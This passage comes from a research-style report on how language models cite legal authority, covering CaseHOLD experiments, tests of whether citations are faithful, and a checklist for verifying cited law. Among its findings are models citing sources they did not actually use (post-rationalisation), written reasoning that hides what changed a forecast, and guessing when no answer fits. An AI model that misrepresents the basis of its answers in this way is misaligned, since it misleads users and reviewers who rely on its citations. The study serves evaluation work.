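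The citation-only scores probably overstate what the models know. In the *CommScope* question, the company's name appears in both the citation and the right option, so a model could match the two without knowing the case. Models can also sometimes find the right answer from the options alone. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a multiple-choice law test with the questions removed and only the four options left. Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 65% right and GPT-OSS 120B got 60%, although guessing would score 25%. Demir did not run CaseHOLD with the options alone, so it is unclear how much of the 74% comes from the citation. GPT-4o-mini could presumably match company names too, yet it scored only 35%, so knowledge of the cases probably explains much of the gap between it and the strongest models.

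Changing the names doesn't remove every clue either. In Arvin's published example, the rewritten passage still contains the section numbers of two federal statutes and a quotation from an opinion, and a model might recognise the dispute from those. This may be difficult. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, found that even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised Swiss court decisions, although they often succeeded with anonymised Wikipedia pages. Newer models may do better.

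### When either clue is enough

Gemini 3.8 Flash answered correctly 74% of the time when given only the citation, 84% when given everything except the citation, and 89% when given both. So for many questions, either source was enough. Removing the citation shows that the model can answer correctly without it, but not which source the model used when it had both.

Something similar happened in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to predict whether claims in the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed. The models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. Both came from judgments the tribunal had already written, so some of the wording gave away the result. A phrase such as "claimant failed to" suggests that the claimant lost.

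The researchers' best simple model used 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 of these as revealing the outcome, and the researchers then trained and tested the simple model with and without them.

| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in testing | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
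| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51, lower than the model did using only phrases that DeepSeek had flagged. Yet hiding those phrases during testing lowered the full model's score by less than 1.5 points, even though it had given some of them very large weights. A small drop after removing a clue therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't using it.

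The list of 200 phrases is imprecise. On a sample of 30, DeepSeek agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about which ones revealed the result. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of wage claim. It may predict success because such claims often succeed, not because it reveals the result. The model in these tests was a simple classifier that cites no law, so the study is a warning about how to interpret tests like Demir's rather than evidence about chatbots.

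A better test would make the passage and the citation point to different answers. Researchers could keep a CaseHOLD passage but replace its citation with that of a well-known case whose holding is among the wrong options. A model that relies on the passage would keep its answer, while one that relies on recognising the case would switch to the well-known case's holding.

### Taking away the right holding

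In all the CaseHOLD tests above, one of the options was right. In practice, a search may find no authority that supports the point, and the right response is to say so. In the main experiment, Demir added a sixth option, that the court had cited the case for none of the listed holdings. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, chosen at random, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

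In one passage, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The substitute holding is about claims and remedies that someone failed to raise or pursue in time. It shares the passage's theme of remedies and delay, and all six generative models (ordinary language models that write their answers) chose it.

Demir also tested four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. The *wrong-pick rate* is how often a model chose a holding when no correct one was offered. The *false-abstention rate* is how often a model answered that there was no correct holding when one was offered.

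| Model | Type | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
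| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always answered "none" would make no wrong picks but would reject every right holding. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir tested separately, had a wrong-pick rate of 21.8%, lower than any in the table, but it also rejected the right holding 58.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 questions with their correct answers, it had a wrong-pick rate of 38.1% and a false-abstention rate of 7.2%, close to Gemini's.

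With a decision model, the user can trade wrong picks against false abstentions by setting the probability above which the software answers "none". Lowering this threshold produces fewer wrong picks and more false abstentions. With the threshold set to match Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2%, pplx-decider correctly answered "none" to 57.7% of the questions with no right holding, compared with 43.5% when it gave its most probable answer. Gemini did so for 62.2%.

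### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Arvin's results had already suggested that models are more likely to be right when they agree. When all eight models gave the same answer to an ordinary CaseHOLD question, they were right 92% of the time, but accuracy was 40% when they split between three answers.

Demir turned this into a rule under which the software accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider picks the same option, and otherwise sends the question to a person. On the 3,720 questions that Demir used to compare such rules, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily, since the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share with a good outcome barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. Good outcomes include questions sent to a person because none of the options was right, so people would have to check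 more than 12.7% of the questions in total.

The rule avoids 9.0 wrong citations per hundred questions and adds 9.7 unnecessary checks, so it is worth using if k, Demir's penalty for a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary check, is above about 1.1. In legal work, k is almost certainly higher than that. If k is 10, the best policies for most pairs of models send more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

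The rule can't catch a mistake that both models make. Since 9.4% of answers were still wrong citations, pplx-decider must have chosen the same wrong holding as Gemini in about half of the cases where Gemini cited a wrong one. Two models that have learned from similar text to cite the same familiar law are likely to agree on it even when it doesn't apply. For example, all seven models in Wang and Suresh's study leaned towards the American system in English, so asking a second one would have been a weak check.

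### Why models choose a wrong holding

A high wrong-pick rate could mean that models misread the passages, or that they detect that no option fits well but choose the closest one anyway. The second explanation fits the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmark scoring rewards guessing. The paper proposes changing how existing benchmarks are scored, because a few new hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guesses.

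Models also guess outside law, which suggests that guessing is a general habit. Molfetta and colleagues replaced the right option in multiple-choice tests with a statement that none of the options was correct. On law questions, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 51.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.6% to 46.4% for GPT-OSS 120B. On medical questions, it fell from 91.7% to 62.7% and from 90.1% to 70.7%, respectively. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that most models tended to answer general questions even when the supplied text lacked enough information, and that larger models were not clearly better.

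The models may also have answered as if a right answer was almost always available, as it is in most exams. Suppose the passage and options are five times as likely when the right holding is missing as when it is present. A model that starts with a 5% probability that the holding is missing would raise it to 21% and probably still choose a holding. If it started with the true share, 31%, it would reach about 70% and answer "none". Demir's instructions did not give the share. Including it would show how many of the wrong picks come from this assumption.

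Guessing doesn't explain all the wrong picks, though. In Demir's pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's average stated confidence in its wrong picks was 0.91, which doesn't look like deliberate guessing. Some wrong picks may also be defensible. Courts often state the same rule in different words, so a holding from another case can sometimes fit the passage.

The generative models were mostly small and inexpensive, and Demir set those that can reason to their lowest level above none. The best models of late 2026 may do better, but more reasoning does not reliably help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at withholding an answer. In another study it describes, models silently assumed, 41% of the time, facts that the user had left out. A model that does this with a legal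 question could cite a law that applies only if the assumed facts are true.

Demir's results therefore don't show that models favour common authorities. The passage already names the case, and the options are holdings without case names, so the model never chooses between a famous authority and an obscure one. Choosing the closest holding takes some understanding of the passage, but not a judgement about which law applies. Demir has published every model's answers, so researchers could look for an effect of familiarity without running the models again. They could find the cases the wrong holdings came from, count how often courts cite each one, and check whether models chose holdings from frequently cited cases more often than equally similar holdings from rarely cited ones.

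## Whether an attached source is the reason for the answer

Suppose someone asks how long they have to appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the software attaches the text of Rule 4 to the question. The model answers 60 days and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B). It may have taken the deadline from the attached text, or it may have remembered it from training and cited the rule because the text agreed. The answer would be the same either way unless the attached text gave a different deadline. If the text said 45 days, a model that relied on it would answer 45, while a model that relied on memory would still answer 60.

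### Support and faithfulness

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the software retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on what the model wrote. The researchers call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees.

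In one example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one saying that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers from its training might still cite the first document. That citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the model didn't use the document to reach it. The model might also cite the second document because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation is neither correct nor faithful.

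A citation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that the model did not base its answer on the cited source. If Rule 4 does give 60 days, the rule supports the answer, and a reader can open it to confirm the deadline. An answer can also be legally wrong despite a faithful citation, as when a model relies on a repealed statute. Faithfulness matters here because an answer from memory can reflect how common a law is in training text, even when a suitable document is attached.

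### When the citation is written

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. Others retrieve documents, write an answer without citations, and then match sources to it. Wallat and colleagues class both designs as unfaithful by construction, because the citations play no part in producing the answer. In a third design, the model reads the documents and writes the answer and its citations together, so the citations may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

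van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model of the third kind, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed the model's tendency to add a citation. One early step matched a name in the question, such as Uganda, with the same name in the document. The model's internal state at the point where it wrote the answer was not among the most decisive influences.

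Strengthening the relevant parts of the network by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. So in this model, whether it cites a source can change while the answer stays the same. The main experiments used short factual questions with one document each, which is much simpler than choosing between several statutes.

### Removing a source

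The most direct test of faithfulness is to take the source away. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) writes it as a score for document d and claim c:

score(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

If a model answers "60 days" 95% of the time with Rule 4 attached and 20% of the time without it, the score is the difference, 0.75, and the rule accounts for most of the "60 days" answers the model gives when it is attached.

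*Legal-R1* (2026), which describes a search system for Chinese law, compares answers with and without search, and the retrieved text evidently changed them. Asked for Article 14 of the consumer protection law, the system reproduced the current text when it could search. Without search, the trained model gave an older version that lacked a clause on personal information, and when asked for Article 36 of another statute, it recited Article 32. Scores rose on 364 of 500 such questions when the researchers added search and a step that reorders the results.

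A low score does not prove that the model ignored the source. As in the CaseHOLD tests, another clue may have been enough to produce the same answer. The model may have used the rule when it was there, and relied on memory or on a second document with the same deadline when it was not.

A model's own account of its reasoning is no substitute for the test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed news articles one at a time from the material given to a forecasting model. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the written reasoning (correlation 0.215), so an article could alter the forecast without much altering the explanation.

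### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model's answer comes from the passage it cites. They gave Command R+, which Cohere had trained to cite retrieved documents, real questions and five Wikipedia passages for each. They then added a short phrase from the model's cited answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. A model that had used the original passage would have little reason to cite the altered one.

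The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had already cited it for another statement, and in 12% when it was on an unrelated subject. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

The 57% figure is the rate at which one model cited a passage that researchers had altered to attract a citation. It does not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, though later papers often report it as the share of citations that models attach after writing the answer.

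Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. After the words were planted, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before, so the planted words made citations slightly less common. The 55% in the original study may have a similar explanation.

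When the researchers altered a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. The control rate for these passages is zero by definition. In one case, the model was asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the researchers added four words from the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary.

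Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

The paper acknowledges another reading of all these results. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, the passage does contain the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. The test shows that citations follow matching words, but not where the answer came from.

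### Replacing a fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the attached passages or from memory. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

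| Model | Answers classified | From memory | Answers from memory that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

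The models usually followed the passages. When the larger ones answered from memory, they nearly always still cited a passage that no longer matched the answer. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more than smaller ones, perhaps because they had memorized more, but the study did not measure how often each fact appeared in training text.

How often a model answers from memory instead of the source depends on how plausible the source's false value is. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates by 2 to 5 years, the two largest Qwen models answered from memory 4.6% and 8.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% and 17.6% when the dates changed by 120 to 200 years. Models seem to rely less on a source when it conflicts sharply with their memory. Amendments to a statute usually make plausible changes, such as from 60 days to 45, so the lower rates may be the better guide for law, although none of the questions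 was legal.

Unexpectedly, 140 of the largest Qwen model's answers gave both the false value from the passages and the value from the model's memory, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20%. Such an answer is arguably the best one for a user with a legal question, because it reveals the conflict.

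Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the cited passage from answers based on memory. Abbas and colleagues say this is because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, where a support check has nothing to detect. In their experiment, though, the cited passage always contradicted the remembered value, so the software was also at fault for missing a contradiction that a careful reader would have noticed.

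Replacing a fact in the attached source shows whether the model follows the source or its training when the two disagree, but not how much each contributes when they agree, as they do in most legal research.

### Following a source that is wrong

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by following a source too readily. Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how pairs of EU legal acts affect each other, for example whether one repeals another or extends its period of validity. Models answered the questions with no documents, with the two real documents, and with altered versions of them. The altered versions pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. They changed dates, scope or exceptions, or the relation between provisions, or added distracting material. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

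| Model | No documents | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so three of these models did worse than chance with the altered documents. That is strong evidence that the answers depended on the documents. The better a model did with the real documents, the further its score with the altered ones fell below its score with no documents. Accuracy dropped especially sharply on questions about implied repeal, where a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it. Gemini's accuracy on these questions fell from 98.8% to 4.7%.

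When the researchers altered only a fifth of the text, GPT-OSS 20B answered 35.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.9% when it had no documents.

Molfetta and colleagues call this excessive deference to authority and find it worse in law than in medicine. GPT-OSS 120B did much better on medicine than on law, scoring 54.8% with misleading medical material. But Gemini did almost as badly on medicine (18.8%) as on law. Deferring to the attached text is not always a mistake. A person who had never read a particular EU regulation and was given a copy with a false date would also get the answer wrong. The clearer failures are the questions that a model answered correctly without documents but got wrong with the misleading text attached. For GPT-OSS 120B, these make up at least 49% of the total, though some of its original answers were presumably lucky guesses.

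The main results combine all the kinds of alteration, so they do not show whether false dates mislead models more than false scope clauses do. They also provide little evidence about familiarity, though false documents would have had less effect if models had been relying on well-known law. The greater danger in this experiment was that a model would accept whatever law the software supplied.

### A citation without its text

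A model may also defer to the mere appearance of a citation. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models claims with an author, a publication and a year, but no text from the source. They paired both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. About 30,000 of the 110,282 claims were legal holdings from CaseHOLD.

Attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, by between 3.2 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22.3 (Llama 3.1). Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the models, so fabrication can't be the only cause. On false claims, a fabricated citation reduced errors in three models and increased them in three. An unfamiliar citation therefore seems to make some models more likely to reject a claim, even when it is true.

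Legal claims showed the smallest effects, and the prestige of the publication made almost no difference in any field. This is mild evidence against models deferring to famous names. But for legal claims, prestige meant the ranking of law journals. The experiment did not vary whether a decision came from the Supreme Court or a trial court, which matters far more to lawyers.

### Commercial legal research tools

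In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three products that retrieve legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing the products, so they could not later pick the questions that made the products look worst. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

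"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's product on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 without search. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions completely and accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

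Magesh and colleagues then looked for the causes of each hallucination, and found that there could be several. One was *inapplicable authority*, which means the answer cites or discusses a document from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court, or one that a court has overruled.

| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
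| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates shows that roughly 6% to 8% of all answers from each product cite inapplicable authority. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use may be lower. The figures are for the products as of spring 2024.

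Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in the tax court. In another answer, it presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overruled it. These errors resemble the 30-day answer to the question about the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the cited documents are real and on a related subject.

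Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, a model may follow the general rule instead of the retrieved document because it saw far more text about the general rule in training. This would fit the familiarity explanation. They could not test it because the products list the documents they retrieve but not the excerpts the model received. In the tax court example, the excerpt may have omitted the fact that showed the case did not apply, or the model may have ignored that fact.

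Westlaw's product also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which is nearly the reverse of post-rationalisation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations in a second pass and leaves out cases that Westlaw's own citator has flagged. If so, users cannot see which case the statement came from, which makes the claims most likely to be wrong the hardest to check.

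*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same shift more generally. Legal AI systems without retrieval tend to invent citations. Those with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, so their errors are more often about whether a source applies than whether it exists.

### How search can favour popular cases

A model can follow its sources faithfully and still cite common authorities, because the search software may have ranked those authorities first. Some systems explicitly use a case's citation count in the ranking. Others search the descriptions that later courts gave when they cited a case, which gives frequently cited cases more text to match, as in the Australian citation experiment.

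Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, measured how much of the benefit comes from popularity. They took the facts of 3,231 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and searched for the earlier decisions that the court had cited in each. The baseline was BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The score for later descriptions adds up the matches:

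score(q, d) = Σ BM25(q, w)

Here q is the query, d is a case, and the sum runs over every passage w where a case earlier than the query's cites d. The software combines this ranking with the ranking based on each case's own text.

| Ranking method | Cited cases found in top 100 | Cited cases found in top 1,000 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count alone | 15.1% | 39.2% | 4.6 |
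| Text search | 29.5% | 62.3% | 10.1 |
| Text search and citation count | 35.6% | 70.9% | 9.0 |
| Text search and later descriptions | 51.0% | 79.6% | 15.8 |

Selecting cases by citation count alone, ignoring the facts, found 39% of the right ones. Adding citation count to text search brought more of the right cases into the top 1,000 results but lowered mean average precision, which gives the most credit to right cases near the top of the list. A model usually uses only the first few results, so adding citation count could make its sources worse even when the full list contains more of the right cases.

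Later descriptions did much better than citation count, so their content clearly helps, but popularity may also contribute. Liu and colleagues shuffled the match scores among cases with similar citation counts, keeping each case's number of matching descriptions the same. The share found in the top 1,000 fell only from 79.6% to 79.3%. The number of matching descriptions therefore seems to matter more than how closely each one matches, and popular cases have more descriptions to match. But a description has to share words with the query to count at all, so they warn that the shuffle does not separate popularity from content.

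Citation count did not help on American federal opinions, where tuning the combination gave it a weight of zero. Later descriptions still raised the share of cited cases in the top 1,000 from 54.1% to 70.2%. Citation count may be less useful there because the collection is much larger, at 1.84 million opinions.

Both collections count a result as correct if a court cited it, and courts favour prominent cases. A method that scores well may therefore have learned the courts' citation habits as well as the law. None of these figures shows whether the top result governed the dispute.

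Source-removal tests would not detect this kind of popularity effect. If the search returns a famous but inapplicable case and the model relies on it, removing the case changes the answer, so the citation passes as faithful. Researchers would also have to vary the search results. For example, they could give the model the governing case and a more famous one in random order, and run the search with and without citation counts in the ranking.

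### Tracing a citation to training text

A closed-book answer has no attached source to remove. The nearest equivalent is the model's training text, which researchers can examine only if the developer has published it.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. For a legal citation, it can show which training documents contain the exact string. This helps with questions about frequency because researchers can check the training text itself instead of relying on a proxy such as citation count.

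A match does not show that the matching document caused the citation. A string like "30 days after entry of the judgment" may occur in thousands of documents, and the tool cannot identify which of them, if any, influenced the citation. The model may also have learned the rule from a summary in different words, which an exact search would miss. Some strings follow a pattern, so a model could produce the correct name of a statute without memorising any document that contains it.

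If the name of a case appears nowhere in the training text, the model must have assembled it. But a match no longer proves that a case is real. Since 2023, so many articles have discussed the fictitious case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* that its name probably appears often in a newer model's training text.

Influence estimates try to measure cause directly. They approximate how the probability of an output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. For a citation c, a question q and a document d, a common form is

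influence(d, c) ≈ ∇log P(c | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(d)

The last term is the direction in which training on d would push the model's internal numbers, and the first is the direction that would make c more likely. If the two point the same way, d has a positive influence. H describes how strongly the rest of the training text holds each number in place. Researchers can't compute H exactly for a large model, so they use approximations, which can be poor. The formula also describes a small change in one document's weight, but the model may have learned a common rule from thousands of documents, and deleting any one of them would have almost no effect.

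Even a perfect estimate of each training document's influence would not show whether a model cites a law because it applies. A closed-book model learns both how common a law is and when it applies from its training text. A document explaining that parties have 60 days when they sue a federal agency would make the correct citation more likely by teaching the model when the rule applies, but so would a list of citations that only repeats the rule's number. To separate the two effects, researchers could sort the training documents by whether they connect the rule to the facts that trigger it, then compare the combined influence of each group. Retraining the model without one group would test the comparison directly, but for now that is affordable only with small models.

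## How to check that a cited authority governs

A model can base its answer faithfully on an attached statute that is the wrong one for the case. Detecting this error requires comparing the law with the facts, whatever led the model to cite it. The steps below check whether a cited authority exists, is on topic, supports the claim, applies and governs.

| Step | What a database lookup can settle | What needs legal judgement |
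|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve the citation | Whether the name, number and page lead to one real document | Whether a document missing from the database exists elsewhere |
| 2. Read the provision | Its exact wording | What the words mean, and whether a passage in a case is part of the holding |
| 3. Fix the place and date | Which version was in force in a given place on a given day | Which place and which day count for this dispute |
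| 4. Test the scope conditions | Where the law sets out its scope and defines its terms | Whether the facts meet the conditions |
| 5. Look for displacing rules | Cross-references and express exceptions | Whether two rules conflict, and which one prevails |
| 6. Check later treatment | Recorded amendments, repeals and later cases that cite this one | Whether a later decision undermines the point at issue |
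| 7. Compare the text with the claim | Whether quoted words appear in the source | Whether the source supports everything the claim asserts |

The order of the steps matters in the question about the Department of Veterans Affairs. A checker who first compared the text with the claim would find that the cited rule does give 30 days, and might stop before reaching the 60-day rule that governs. Whenever the fifth step reveals a rule that displaces the cited one, the checker has to repeat the process from the second step with the new rule.

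### Resolving the citation and reading the source

Besides the page on which a case begins, an American citation often gives a *pincite*, the page that supports the point, such as 767 in "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the citation errors in real court filings into five types:

- the case does not exist;
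- the name belongs to one case and the volume and page to another;
- the pincite leads to the wrong page of the right case;
- the quoted words do not appear in the case;
- the case does not support the point.

One test of whether AI can find such errors uses 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, with errors planted in half of them. The test also includes 300 statements of case holdings that models had written for the study by Dahl and colleagues, each checked by hand. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. Other courts had cited the cases with errors about as often as those without, so a model could not succeed only by recognising landmark cases.

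Five models then worked through 390 of the excerpts as agents. They had up to 30 steps per excerpt to search the web and the Free Law Project's CourtListener database and to open the opinions they found. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of errors that five of these six systems found, and the share of flagged passages that contained an error.

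| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Wrong pincite | 53% | 19% | 51% | 26% | unclear |
| Misquotation | 95% | 79% | 64% | 43% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content | 83% | 60% | 49% | 51% | 66% |
| All errors | 84% | 67% | 65% | 55% | 63% |
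| Flagged passages with a real error | 41% | 17% | 29% | 21% | 76% |

The paper gives 3.6% for Claude Code on pincites, with a margin of error of 14 points, which looks like a misprint.

The strongest agents found every nonexistent case, but these were fairly easy to find because Liu and colleagues cited them to made-up series of law reports. A fake citation to a plausible volume and page in a real series would be harder to spot. The misquotations were probably harder to catch than most real ones, since the researchers replaced only a word or two with synonyms. Pincites were difficult because the page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

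False alarms were common too. About six in ten of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained no error. Some false alarms occurred because agents treated a failed search as proof that a case was invented. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. For one of them, *Walters v. Benedict College*, GPT-5 took the careful step of searching the web after CourtListener returned nothing, and found another federal court's opinion that cited the case.

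The agents also found more than ten human mistakes in the briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. But checking was slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts had two citations or fewer. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

All five error types concern the first two steps and the last. A lawyer could quote a real case accurately, give the right page and describe its holding correctly, even if the case comes from the wrong state or rests on a statute the legislature has since replaced. An agent could get a perfect score on this test without noticing either problem.

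### Why checking has not become less necessary

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT invents citations. They gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been ChatGPT's free default, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a reader has more to check even at the same rate.

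When drafting legal documents, GPT-4o cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other courts, while for GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. This suggests that newer models depend less on landmark cases. They may be responding more closely to the facts in the prompt, or they may know more cases. We can't tell which from these figures, because nobody graded whether the cited cases governed. Less famous cases are also harder to verify, because free databases are more likely to lack them.

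### A clinic in Riyadh

The middle steps, on place, date and scope, are easiest to follow with a matched pair of questions. Both ask whether the GDPR applies to the patient records of a clinic in Riyadh that has no office or staff in the European Union. In the first, a German tourist falls ill in Riyadh and the clinic treats her there. In the second, the clinic sells video consultations to people in Germany through a German-language website with prices in euros.

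The first two steps are quick, because the GDPR exists and Article 3 sets out its territorial scope. The third step is easier to get wrong, because a search for Article 3 may lead to the British government's legislation website. That website publishes the United Kingdom's version of the law, which has been separate since the end of 2020, while the EU publishes its own version on a site called EUR-Lex. On the British site, the 2016 view of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the GDPR's official designation, carries a notice that another version superseded it on 31 December 2020. A hasty reader could mistake this for a sign that Article 3 is out of date. The EU version is the one to read for patients in Germany, whereas for patients in Manchester it would be the British one, which the website lists as up to date to 15 February 2026.

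The fourth step is to test the conditions in Article 3. The first paragraph applies the GDPR when an organisation handles personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union, wherever the handling takes place. The clinic has no such establishment. The second paragraph, which IITR's *EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) Article 3* reproduces, covers organisations outside the Union. It applies to the data of people "who are in the Union" if the handling relates to offering them goods or services there, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour within the Union.

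| Condition in Article 3 | Tourist treated in Riyadh | Video care for people in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has an establishment in the EU | No | No |
| The patient is in the EU | No | Yes |
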